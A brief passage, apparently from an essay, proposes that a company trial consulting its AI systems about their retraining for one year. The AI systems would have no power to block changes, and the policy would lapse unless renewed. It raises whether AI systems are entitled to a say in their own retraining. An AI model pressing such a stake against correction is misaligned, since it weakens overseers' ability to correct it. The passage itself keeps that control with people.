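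For a decision like the one about retraining, the staff can reasonably act on an argument they only partly follow if they can undo the action later. For example, the company could consult its AI systems about retraining for a trial period of one year, give them no power to block a change, and let the policy lapse unless people renew it. That wouldn't settle whether AI systems are entitled to a say, but it would limit the harm if a sincere adviser had persuaded the staff of the wrong answer.
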